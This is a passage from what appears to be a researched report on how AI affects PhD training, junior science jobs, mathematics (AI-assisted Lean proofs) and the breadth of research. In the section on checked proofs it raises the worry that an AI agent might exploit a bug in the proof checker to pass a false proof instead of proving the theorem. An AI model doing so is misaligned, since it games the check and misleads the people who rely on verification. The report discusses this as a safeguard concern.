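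Pangram rated 90% of the flagged STEM abstracts as entirely AI-generated, but it flags many abstracts that an LLM has only lightly edited, so this rating doesn't show that AI did the thinking or even the drafting. It also misses many abstracts that an LLM has rewritten. The true share of students who used an LLM on their abstracts is therefore probably above 29%, and that figure is weak evidence of how much work they handed over.

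Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Even if every disclosure came from a dissertation with detected AI writing, about five in six dissertations in that group disclosed nothing. Gross and colleagues disclose that they had Claude draft parts of their own paper and then substantially revised those parts.

The researchers also used graduates' LinkedIn profiles to see where they went to work. Among people from the same programme and cohort, those whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. The difference was clearest among graduates who had also been undergraduates in the United States. In that group, according to 李惠钰, AI users were 17% less likely than others to enter academia and 16% more likely to enter industry.

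### Why the career gap does not show harm

Comparing graduates of the same programme and cohort removes the effects of a department's reputation and that year's job market, but not differences in what students want. Gross told *Nature* that students who plan to leave academia may be more willing to use AI because they don't expect anyone to judge them by their dissertation. Many students also have a job lined up before they finish writing, so they may choose a career before they use AI.

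A small difference in AI use between students bound for academia and those bound for industry would be enough to produce the gap. Suppose 200 students finish a programme, 80 bound for academia and 120 for industry, and AI harms nobody's training. If 21 of the 80 (26%) and 39 of the 120 (33%) use AI to write their abstracts, then 35% of the AI users (21 of 60) enter academia, compared with 42% of the others (59 of 140), which makes AI users 17% less likely to do so.

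Ability could have a similar effect, since a struggling student may rely more on AI and would have found it hard to get an academic job anyway. The weaker link among graduates who had studied abroad also fits an explanation based on motives, because many of them probably use an LLM to correct their English, whatever career they plan. A job in industry is not a sign of poor training, since companies usually pay more and universities have fewer posts.

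Some students may still have learned less. Gross suspects that using AI to construct scientific arguments weakens the skills that students develop by working out ideas for themselves. To find out, researchers would have to test what graduates can do without AI, ideally after randomly assigning some students to write without it.

### Experiments on learning with AI

Nobody seems to have run such a trial with PhD students. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) report the closest large one in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. It covered about 7,200 students in 55 undergraduate and graduate classes in applied STEM subjects such as statistics and machine learning. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got them at once and which waited a term. The researchers compared how exam scores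 changed in the two groups, using only exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision.

Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (SD) when the researchers analysed individual students and by 0.26 SD when they analysed whole classes. An SD measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of this size would move a student from the middle of a class to about the 60th or 63rd percentile. The estimates are imprecise, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.6 SD. The researchers detected no change in students' engagement or satisfaction.

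The tools included tutors, practice questions and role-playing exercises, and most instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. The trial therefore tested AI together with the effort instructors put into designing the tools. Students in the classes that waited could presumably use ordinary chatbots, so the trial also did not compare AI with no AI.

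In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students could use AI in half the rooms but not in the others. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students from the AI rooms scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. About three-quarters of this gain remained a week later. Students in the AI rooms had spent less time writing and more time reading. Stronger students tended to gain more than weaker ones, so AI could widen the gap between them.

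Four other experiments, discussed below, found the opposite. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes the one with school pupils, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the other three.

| People who used AI | Their results without it, compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|
| School pupils practising mathematics (about 1,000 in the trial) | 17% lower in the exam, after doing 48% better in practice |
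| Participants doing short tasks (1,222 across several trials) | about 0.42 SD lower immediately afterwards |
| Professional software engineers learning a new code library | 17% lower on a quiz, or 0.74 SD |
| Learners with an unrestricted chatbot (120 in the trial) | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |

If scores follow a bell curve, a typical software engineer who had used AI did worse on the quiz than about 77% of those who had not. The engineers with AI learned less, and they did not finish significantly faster.

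*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. In one of its experiments, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. The researchers randomly gave 191 of them an AI assistant for some problems, and they could type "answer?" and copy the solution. Once they had to work alone, they solved fewer problems and gave up more readily than people who had worked alone throughout.

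The results differ partly because people used AI in different ways. In the trials with 1,222 people, the harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI draft their essays wrote better ones at first, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote without it. Those who asked it to explain concepts kept their gains in test scores. But people chose how to use AI, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that those who ask for explanations may already be more able or motivated.

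The experiment with school pupils avoids that problem, because the researchers also tested a version of the AI tool that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of solutions. This version largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). Together with the trial by Li and colleagues, this is fairly good evidence that AI helps students learn when it makes them think through problems themselves, but can damage learning when it does that work for them. A coding agent that returns a finished analysis is much closer to the harmful kind of tool.

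One experiment also gives evidence on whether people who learn with AI can check its work. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 management consultants did data science tasks that were new to them. Those with AI did the tasks better, but they were worse at answering technical questions about the work and at identifying AI's limitations, and they had more confidence in it.

These experiments lasted between an hour and a few terms, while an American PhD takes more than five years. A student who lets an agent write her code in her first year may learn to read code well by her fourth, or may never need to. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* found that none of the learning studies it reviewed tested whether people could still verify AI's work after a delay. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (de Freitas, Alves and colleagues,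 2026) leaves the effect of heavy LLM use on research skills to future work.

### Which first jobs are most exposed

*AI is threatening science jobs. Which ones are most at risk*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, draws on interviews with more than four dozen researchers who use AI. Many said AI was already reducing demand for people who write code or do basic data analysis, work often done by graduate students and postdocs. Xuanhe Zhao, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said some basic roles in computer modelling were already becoming obsolete because AI does the work much better than entry-level scientists.

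*AI浪潮下，哪些科研岗位会受到冲击* (刘霞, 2026), a Chinese account of the article, includes more of the interviews. A computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that if she had started her laboratory five years earlier, she would have automatically hired a research programmer, but that she may no longer need one. Because no one is laid off in such cases, job seekers see only that fewer posts are advertised.

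Most interviewees thought that senior scientists who run projects were safer for now, as were laboratory technicians and junior scientists who do experiments by hand. Delicate work is still difficult for robots. 刘霞 also describes a University of Virginia study which found that scientists kept using labour-intensive imaging to determine protein structures after AlphaFold 2 appeared, because many structures are still hard for AI to predict accurately. A specialised model can take over part of a job and leave the harder cases to people.

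Those harder cases may not suit a beginner. Claus Wilke, a computational biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, worries that laboratories now get more output for less money in a way that harms the next generation of scientists. His concern is broader than the smaller number of junior scientists on AI-augmented papers, because it includes students who never get a first post and so cannot appear on any paper.

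The interviews help show how laboratory heads think, but everyone interviewed used AI, and nobody counted jobs. The clearest number in 刘霞's account is from a related occupation, translation, where membership of the American Translators Association's science and technology division fell by 26% in less than two and a half years. Some of those members may have left the association without leaving the profession.

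### What early-career researchers expect

Junior scientists are less pessimistic than predictions about them would suggest, at least when they aren't asked directly. For *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026), part of the long-running Harbingers project, interviewers asked over 60 early-career researchers in six countries more than 50 questions each. The researchers came to see AI as having huge potential but also posing serious challenges.

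The interviewers asked no questions about job security. The project's researchers collected what people said about it while answering other questions about AI, so they would have missed anyone who was worried but did not mention it. They chose interviewees by convenience and used Google's NotebookLM for the first analysis. The interviewers found its report highly plausible, but NotebookLM was poor at picking out unusual cases, which might include the people whose careers AI had already changed.

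*Are AI-empowered early career researchers proving to be the harbingers of change?* (2026) draws on the project's last two rounds, with more than 150 researchers in eight countries. They were experimenting with AI ahead of others, but institutions evaluated them largely by counting, which limited how much they could change. Those in their twenties used AI more and seemed to adopt it more deliberately to advance their careers. A student who spends a year learning a method that AI can already apply may understand her field better than her peers but have fewer papers when she applies for a job.

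Mathematicians seem more worried. About 70% of early-career mathematicians surveyed by doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were reconsidering an academic future (Radar Digital, *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 2026).

### Telling AI's effect from funding cuts

Hiring figures do not yet show whether AI is reducing the number of first jobs in science. IBTimes UK's *AI Jobs at Risk* (2026) reports that employment of young workers in fields highly exposed to AI has fallen by 13% since the launch of ChatGPT. But that figure covers the whole economy, and most junior university posts depend on grants rather than sales.

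*AI early career fears rise, but employers focus on evolution* (Tyler, 2026) summarises a British report in which most employers expected early-career roles to evolve over the next three years rather than disappear. None expected large-scale job losses, according to Prospects Luminate, but employers thought routine tasks such as drafting and basic research were most at risk. The report covers all kinds of employers, so "basic research" probably means looking things up. Employers also have some reason to reassure the graduates they hope to recruit.

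Research money at American universities has become scarcer while AI has improved. NIH's success rate and its number of first-time grant winners fell sharply in fiscal year 2025. A laboratory head who loses a grant cannot hire a postdoc, whatever AI can do. Coding agents spread in the same period, so a fall in advertised posts since 2025 could come from scarcer funding or from AI.

The two causes should affect hiring differently. Less federal money would reduce both laboratory and coding posts, mainly in the United States. AI should reduce coding and analysis posts much more than laboratory posts, including in Europe. Job advertisements and PhD admissions, sorted by country and type of work, could show which pattern fits better, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

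Even then, the causes may be hard to separate within one laboratory. Nanshu Lu, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told *Nature* that she has become more cautious about hiring graduate assistants and postdocs because funding is uncertain and because AI can share some of the work. She might have hired them anyway if she had plenty of money, and without AI she might have had to hire at least one even with little money.

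### What universities and supervisors have changed

Gross and colleagues searched for AI policies at 146 American universities with very high research activity and found few that explicitly address dissertation research. Some departments have written their own. The *Policy on Artificial Intelligence Use in Dissertations, Theses, and Capstones* for the University at Buffalo's economics department allows limited, responsible use of AI and makes students solely responsible for the accuracy and integrity of their work. It treats familiarity with AI as something employers increasingly expect of economists.

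Some supervisors are stricter. In *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees* (2025), an academic refused to examine students who use generative AI for their writing, after discovering the day before a PhD defence that AI had written part of the thesis. The academic's reason is that supervisors have limited hours for training, and reading and correcting AI-generated text is a poor use of them. A student learns much less from comments on a paragraph that an LLM wrote than from comments on her own muddled one.

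Weinberg urges philosophy departments that want strict limits on AI use to set them soon, before unrestricted use becomes normal. He also predicts that administrators will ask why they should pay students to spend years on a dissertation that AI could help them finish in months. The answer depends on whether the main product of a PhD is the dissertation or the training. Hogg described the same disagreement about graduate students' labour.

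Teaching is changing as well. In *Why AI is not replacing scientists* (Fullerton, 2026), postdocs at the University of Waterloo say that science students there learn to use AI to find patterns and explore research directions, but to form hypotheses and design experiments themselves. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* recommends more training in theory, on the grounds that AI is making the skill of running standard analyses less valuable. Both ideas are sensible, but neither source offers evidence that students taught this way are better at catching AI's mistakes.

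Rules on AI writing have had little effect in journals, as He and Bu found, or among ICML's reviewers. A rule for dissertations might work better because a supervisor sees drafts and knows the student, but nobody seems to have tested one.

In the best-tested change, from Li and colleagues' trial, instructors built AI into their own courses and examined students without it. A dissertation has no written exam, but examiners usually question the student in person at a defence. They could give her an AI agent's analysis containing a mistake and ask her to find it.

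## Mathematics, where AI now proves major results

In February 2026, Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, thought his subject was quite "safe" from AI. He had seen no plausible example of an LLM producing a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, quoted him without disagreeing but noted that the state of the art could change quickly. In November, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. By then, many young mathematicians were reconsidering their careers.

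### Why mathematics changed first

The head of the liver laboratory has to grow cells to find out whether her protein drives scarring, but a mathematician needs no experiment. A proof is a chain of steps from accepted assumptions to a claim, and anyone who knows the subject well enough can check it by reading it. A computer can check it too if it is written in a precise enough language, so an AI model can make thousands of attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that pass.

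*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) calls a proof formal if every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. The most popular software for this among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language and proof checker.

Suppose a student wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first states the theorem, using a definition of "even" as twice some whole number. Then she gives the steps. If a = 2k and b = 2m, then:

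a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m)

The sum is twice a whole number, so it is even. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the assumptions or earlier results. If a proof has a gap, the kernel rejects it. Proofs of harder theorems can build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can now have their results checked this way.

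### What a checked proof guarantees

Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its author thinks it means. If the student had mistakenly defined an even number as any whole number, Lean would have accepted a proof that 3 is even. Experts still have to read the definitions and the final statement.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, explains why this matters for AI-written mathematics. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, many with Lean code. Three papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the blog that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on the social network Mastodon. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, though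 its Lean code proves only a lesser result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture.

The checker can also have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though he has not seen one try without being asked. The usual protection is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a new checker called con-leche and a proof that the checker's method cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent.

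### From May to November 2026

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected this number to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

By July, someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to move each point in space to another. It says that if a quantity called the map's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. To check the counterexample, a reader only has to calculate the determinant and confirm that two different points land in the same place. In *A digestion of the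 Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

In August, OpenAI announced ten more advances. In September, it announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

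Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but irregularly, and that in 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this pattern to a function now named after him. His hypothesis about that function gives the tightest possible estimate of the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guided the work to the right version of the real problem. Claude then did much of the technical work, some of it in areas he had not mastered.

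The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it without errors. One independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

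Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The determinant of a square table of numbers adds half of a set of products and subtracts the other half, and a computer can calculate it quickly even for a large table. The permanent adds all the same products, and the proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute it. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The clearest human contribution was the question, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in the late 1970s.

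### Having a proof without understanding it

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone can explain why. Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He also had a prose version written, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he published only the Lean code.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used three AI tools to write a guide to the proof in the language of classical number theory. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the second draft, which is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. These gaps do not affect the Lean proof, which is complete without the guide. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length.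 The shorter version is easier to study, although it is still written in code.

A mathematician who understands a proof can tell which assumptions it needs, whether the method would work on a related problem, and how to teach it. Much of this understanding comes from failed attempts. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) quotes a young mathematician who compared an AI proof to a bridge between two peaks. Every plank is solid, but someone who crosses it never touches the rock of the valley and doesn't learn why the bridge had to be there. The same person pointed out that before AI, people who did not understand a proof could usually ask someone who had worked it out. Another respondent's project had stalled for weeks because it depended on an AI-generated paper that none of its human authors could explain.

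Some mathematicians suggest that explaining AI's proofs could become their main creative work. The survey's term for this is "proof digestion", which includes giving talks, writing survey articles and contributing to textbooks. More than half of the respondents would not want a career in mathematics if this were their main creative work, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey. One respondent doubted that anyone would fund such work on a large scale, and suspected that the idea appealed mostly to people who already had tenure.

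### What young mathematicians told the survey

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), first surveyed their own department. They then ran a second survey, of graduate students and postdocs elsewhere, from 17 September to 8 October 2026. It received 268 responses from almost 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs.

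| Subject | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Brandenberger and colleagues emphasise the 69.9% in their conclusion, and *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives the other figures. The survey asked whether respondents' probability of staying had risen or fallen over the last couple of months, and 69.9% said it had fallen. Someone who went from 90% to 80% counts the same as someone who has decided to quit, so the figure does not show that seven in ten plan to leave. The question did not mention AI, so scarcer research funding may have influenced some answers, although a survey about AI would have made most people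 think of AI first.

Respondents chose to take part, and people upset about AI may have been more likely to. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn that their own opinions may have affected the questions and whom they contacted. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released its 722 papers on 6 October, and all answered before the Riemann proof. Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, understands that other mathematicians are planning a survey with social scientists, which may provide better data.

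Of the 181 respondents who said how they got their AI subscription, 62% used their own money, 23% had access through their department or university, 20% had it through their adviser or research group, and 12% got it free from an AI company (they could choose more than one answer). Some are probably paying for tools they dislike because they fear falling behind. One respondent feared that hiring would come to depend on who can afford the most powerful models.

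The written answers are more mixed. Some respondents said AI had made them much more productive, or that they no longer had to wait to meet their adviser to get a question answered. Another felt less daunted by open problems because AI always gave them somewhere to start, but said they had missed obvious observations that it had not suggested.

Other respondents said AI had damaged the way mathematicians work together. One group showed a visiting student a problem it had agreed to solve with little AI, and the student later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Several respondents now share less of their unfinished work, and one no longer lists open problems at the end of a paper. Professors had several times sent another respondent AI-generated proofs to check, which made the respondent feel demoted from collaborator to checker of a machine's work.

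One respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed. AI could probably do the calculation now, but the project taught the respondent a lot and led to years of mentoring. The respondent urged supervisors to keep giving students such projects even when AI could finish them.

### Will there be jobs?

One respondent imagined a university choosing between a $40,000-a-year postdoc and $2,000 of AI use for a professor, and did not trust administrators to choose well. The comparison is crude, since the postdoc may also teach, but it shows why people without permanent jobs are worried.

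Established mathematicians have more reason to be optimistic. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool for someone at his stage of career, and has used it to prove theorems, prepare teaching notes and proofread exams. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about mathematics departments, raises the possibility that demand for human expertise will grow if AI greatly increases the amount of mathematics people can produce and use. That depends on whether anyone pays for the extra expertise. In October the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced $15 million of support for mathematics, but a critic quoted by DeepTech estimated that this would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs.

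In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) give more specific reasons for optimism. Universities will still need people to teach, and donors have permanently funded some posts with money that generally cannot be spent on anything else. Mathematicians who leave academia have also found good jobs in the past. This last point is less reassuring if AI also takes over analytical work in industry.

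### Judging mathematicians by more than their papers

One respondent asked how a hiring committee would know she was good if an AI could replicate her papers. Etingof and Gerovitch, both in MIT's mathematics department, say that LLMs can now produce a decent result within an hour, sometimes with no human help. They want mathematicians to move away from an "ownership culture", in which careers depend on proving a theorem first and publishing many papers. Hiring committees would still read papers but would no longer rely on them alone. They would give more weight to talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and work with others, which show how well a candidate understands mathematics and chooses problems.

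*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes the same change for graduate students and describes what an oral exam could involve. After a student states a definition, the examiner asks why it is natural and what would go wrong without one of its conditions. After a proof, the examiner asks for the main idea and a possible generalisation. The examiner can also present a failed argument and ask the student to repair it. The student may prepare with AI but has to answer alone.

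The German Mathematical Society has also called for better conditions for young mathematicians, who face the most pressure from evaluation, according to DeepTech. A survey respondent suggested that journals should accept a paper only if an author submits a video lecture explaining it.

The proposed talks and oral exams favour people who are confident and fluent, so they could bring back some of the disadvantage that LLMs have removed for scientists who write in a second language. A department with 300 applicants also would not have time to examine them all, so it would still have to make a shortlist, probably from papers, recommendation letters and reputation.

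Someone who explains a proof well may be poor at finding new ones. This matters less if AI finds most proofs, but then hiring committees would be filling a different job, one that many young mathematicians say they don't want. One respondent had seen no hiring proposal they trusted. Another was tired of tenured professors declaring that understanding is valuable, which did nothing to ease the next generation's anxiety. Nobody seems to have tested whether committees that rely more on conversation choose better mathematicians.

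### Mathematicians who decline to use AI

Some mathematicians avoid AI. *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026), an account of a panel at MIT, calls them "AI vegans". One PhD student in the survey did not use AI because letting it do the thinking at this stage would weaken the student's ability to solve problems. Experiments on learning give this some support. Others objected to AI's effects on society and the environment, or enjoyed mathematics less with it.

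Mathematicians who decline to use AI are at a disadvantage as long as departments judge them by how many papers they publish. The same student saw others who used AI publish more and suspected that they did not fully disclose their use. Another respondent who avoids AI no longer knew which problems to choose, because someone else could use a model to solve any problem already in the literature. A third would rather never use AI but felt forced to use it to compete, and would follow a field-wide agreement to limit it if one existed.

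Etingof and Gerovitch say mathematicians should respect those who make this choice. Their hiring proposals would also help such people, if working slowly does give them a deeper understanding. But one respondent pointed out that the public pays for much of this research and may expect mathematicians to use efficient tools. A mathematician with tenure can more easily ignore that expectation than a postdoc who needs a grant.

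### What does not carry over to the laboratory

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about dangerous AI, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Most laboratory science can't be tested that definitely. The Riemann hypothesis has one exact meaning, and a valid proof settles it permanently. But the claim that a protein drives liver scarring could be true for cells in a dish and false for patients, and each experiment only makes it more or less likely.

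Testing is also slower and more expensive. A checker can reject a bad proof with minutes of computing time, while testing a bad hypothesis in the liver laboratory uses up cells, materials and weeks of a student's work. Even with robots, an AI system would get far fewer results to learn from.

AI may also affect jobs in mathematics and laboratory science differently. It can do nearly all of a beginner's research in pure mathematics, whereas the liver laboratory still needs someone to grow the cells. But mathematics departments also need people to teach large numbers of students, many of them from other subjects, while most laboratory postdocs depend on research grants. DeepTech expects the demand for teaching to give today's young mathematicians a few years to adapt.

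## Does AI narrow what science studies?

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where a computer can check its answers. In most other fields, it works best on questions that already have large datasets. If scientists move towards the questions that suit AI, they could publish more papers about fewer subjects. Four large studies from 2026 seem to reach different conclusions about whether this is happening, mostly because they measure different things.

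### Why AI might narrow research

A specialised model needs many examples to learn from. The head of the liver laboratory could train one on thousands of existing tissue images of a common disease and have a paper within months. She probably could not train one for a rare liver disease with 40 known patients. The rare disease may be the more interesting problem, but she could publish sooner on the common one, and every other laboratory with access to the images has the same incentive. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, which summarises research by the sociologist James Evans and his colleagues, calls the result "collective hill-climbing", meaning that scientists work on the same popular problems instead of looking for better ones.

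LLMs could narrow research even where data are scarce, because a model trained to produce likely text will tend to suggest likely ideas. The political scientist Henry Farrell suggests that LLMs may make science more generic, in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, published in Programmable Mutter. Some evidence fits his worry. LLMs' research ideas often follow the same pattern, and grant proposals with a higher share of LLM-written text were less distinctive.

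Problems can also arise when many scientists rely on the same tools. A field planted with a single crop is efficient to farm, but one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Messeri and Crockett (2024) use this comparison in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* to argue that AI could create two kinds of scientific monoculture.

In a monoculture of knowing, scientists mostly ask the questions that AI tools are good at answering. Messeri and Crockett point out that something similar happened when social scientists moved their studies online. Questionnaires are easy to run on a website, so researchers used them more and measured people's actual behaviour less.

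In a monoculture of knowers, AI tools replace people with different training and experience. For example, some researchers have proposed using LLMs to simulate a study's human participants. The simulated answers reflect the training data and the developers' choices, but a researcher may mistake them for the views of people in general. In an interview with Scientific American, Messeri and Crockett said that a group of people who think differently is more likely to spot false assumptions.

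Scientists may not notice this narrowing. Messeri and Crockett describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all testable hypotheses. This mistake is easier to make when a field is producing many new results, because the field then seems to be studying a wide range of questions.

Shared tools also make agreement between scientists less convincing. In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, Duede and Evans (2024) argue that the more scientists share data, methods and collaborators, the less certainty their agreement adds. If 20 laboratories run the same model on the same mislabelled liver images, all 20 will make the same mistake. In *After science*, Evans and Duede add that people's ability to control nature is beginning to outpace their understanding of it. According to the University of Chicago, the article also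 warns that relying on one efficient method could make science settle too early on established ideas.

These arguments are about what could happen. Some concentration is also useful. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that when many groups work on one problem, they can check one another's results and reach a practical solution sooner. Messeri and Crockett note that new techniques have always tended to create monocultures when scientists rush to exploit them. They think AI is more dangerous than earlier techniques because it applies to so many fields and scientists may trust it as if it were a colleague.

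### Measuring how much ground a set of papers covers

Hao and colleagues tested for narrowing with the natural-science papers from their study of careers. They turned the title and abstract of each paper into an embedding of 768 numbers, which places the paper at a point in a space with 768 dimensions. They then calculated the knowledge extent, KE, of a set of papers in two steps:

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

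KE = max‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of one paper, n is the number of papers, and c is the centre of the set. The second line gives the largest straight-line distance from the centre to any paper. Hao and colleagues call this the "diameter", though it is closer to a radius.

Suppose, for example, that four papers lie in two dimensions at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their centre is (0, 0) and each paper is 1 unit from it, so KE is 1. If someone then publishes a fifth paper on an unusual subject, at (5, 0), the centre moves to (1, 0). The new paper is 4 units from that centre, so KE rises to 4. This one paper quadruples KE but raises the average distance from the centre only from 1 to about 1.8.

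A larger set usually has a larger KE because it has more chances to include an unusual paper. To make the comparison fair, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI-augmented papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each discipline, calculated KE for both samples, and repeated this 1,000 times. A single paper hardly moves the centre of a sample this large, so KE in effect measures how unusual the sample's most unusual paper is.

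The median KE was 4.63% smaller for AI-augmented papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Repeating the sampling keeps a single unusual paper from determining the result, but a small class of such papers could still affect it. For example, if one in 300 non-AI papers were a hospital's annual report filed under medicine, about 96% of the samples would contain at least one.

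Hao and colleagues also calculated the entropy of each set, which is higher when papers are spread evenly over topics. AI-augmented papers had lower entropy in every discipline. Entropy reflects the whole distribution, so a few unusual papers are unlikely to explain the clustering.

### Papers that share a method

A more serious objection is that Hao and colleagues' classifier identified AI-augmented papers by looking for AI in titles and abstracts, and the embeddings came from the same text. Papers that all mention neural networks will probably lie closer together for that reason alone. Papers that all use electron microscopes would probably also cover less ground than the rest of science, but that wouldn't show that microscopes narrow science.

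Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, provide a partial check, because they counted topics instead of measuring distances. They started from 227 million works in OpenAlex, the database Hao and colleagues used, but also covered the social sciences, humanities and computing. An LLM copied the sentences describing the study's methods from each abstract, then listed the methods and labelled each as AI or not. This helped to separate papers that use AI from papers that only discuss it. In a test on 911 abstracts that people had checked, about 86% of the papers the LLM labelled as using AI did use it, and the LLM found about 98% of the papers that used AI.

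In most of the 46 fields, the five most common topics made up a larger share of AI papers than of other papers, by about 20 percentage points. The gap was smaller in a few fields, including education, nursing and computer science, but always in the same direction. Papers that reported some other method were no more concentrated on a few topics than papers that reported no method. This does not fully answer the objection, because "some other method" covers everything from interviews to mass spectrometry. Comparing AI with one other widely used technique would be fairer.

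Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that AI papers still draw on other disciplines. Almost 75% of them cited at least one work in computer science, compared with less than 30% of other papers. When the researchers excluded computer science, AI papers in nearly every field were about as likely as others to cite work from outside their own field.

### Do papers that follow AI research ignore one another?

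When a new field is forming, the papers that build on an early discovery usually cite one another as well. Hao and colleagues measured this with what they call follow-on engagement. If n papers cite the same original paper, and there are k citations among those n papers, then:

engagement = k ÷ [n(n − 1) ÷ 2]

The denominator is the number of citations there would be among these papers if each one cited all the earlier ones. If ten papers cite an original, they could cite one another up to 45 times, so nine citations would give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI-augmented originals, which in this example would mean seven citations instead of nine.

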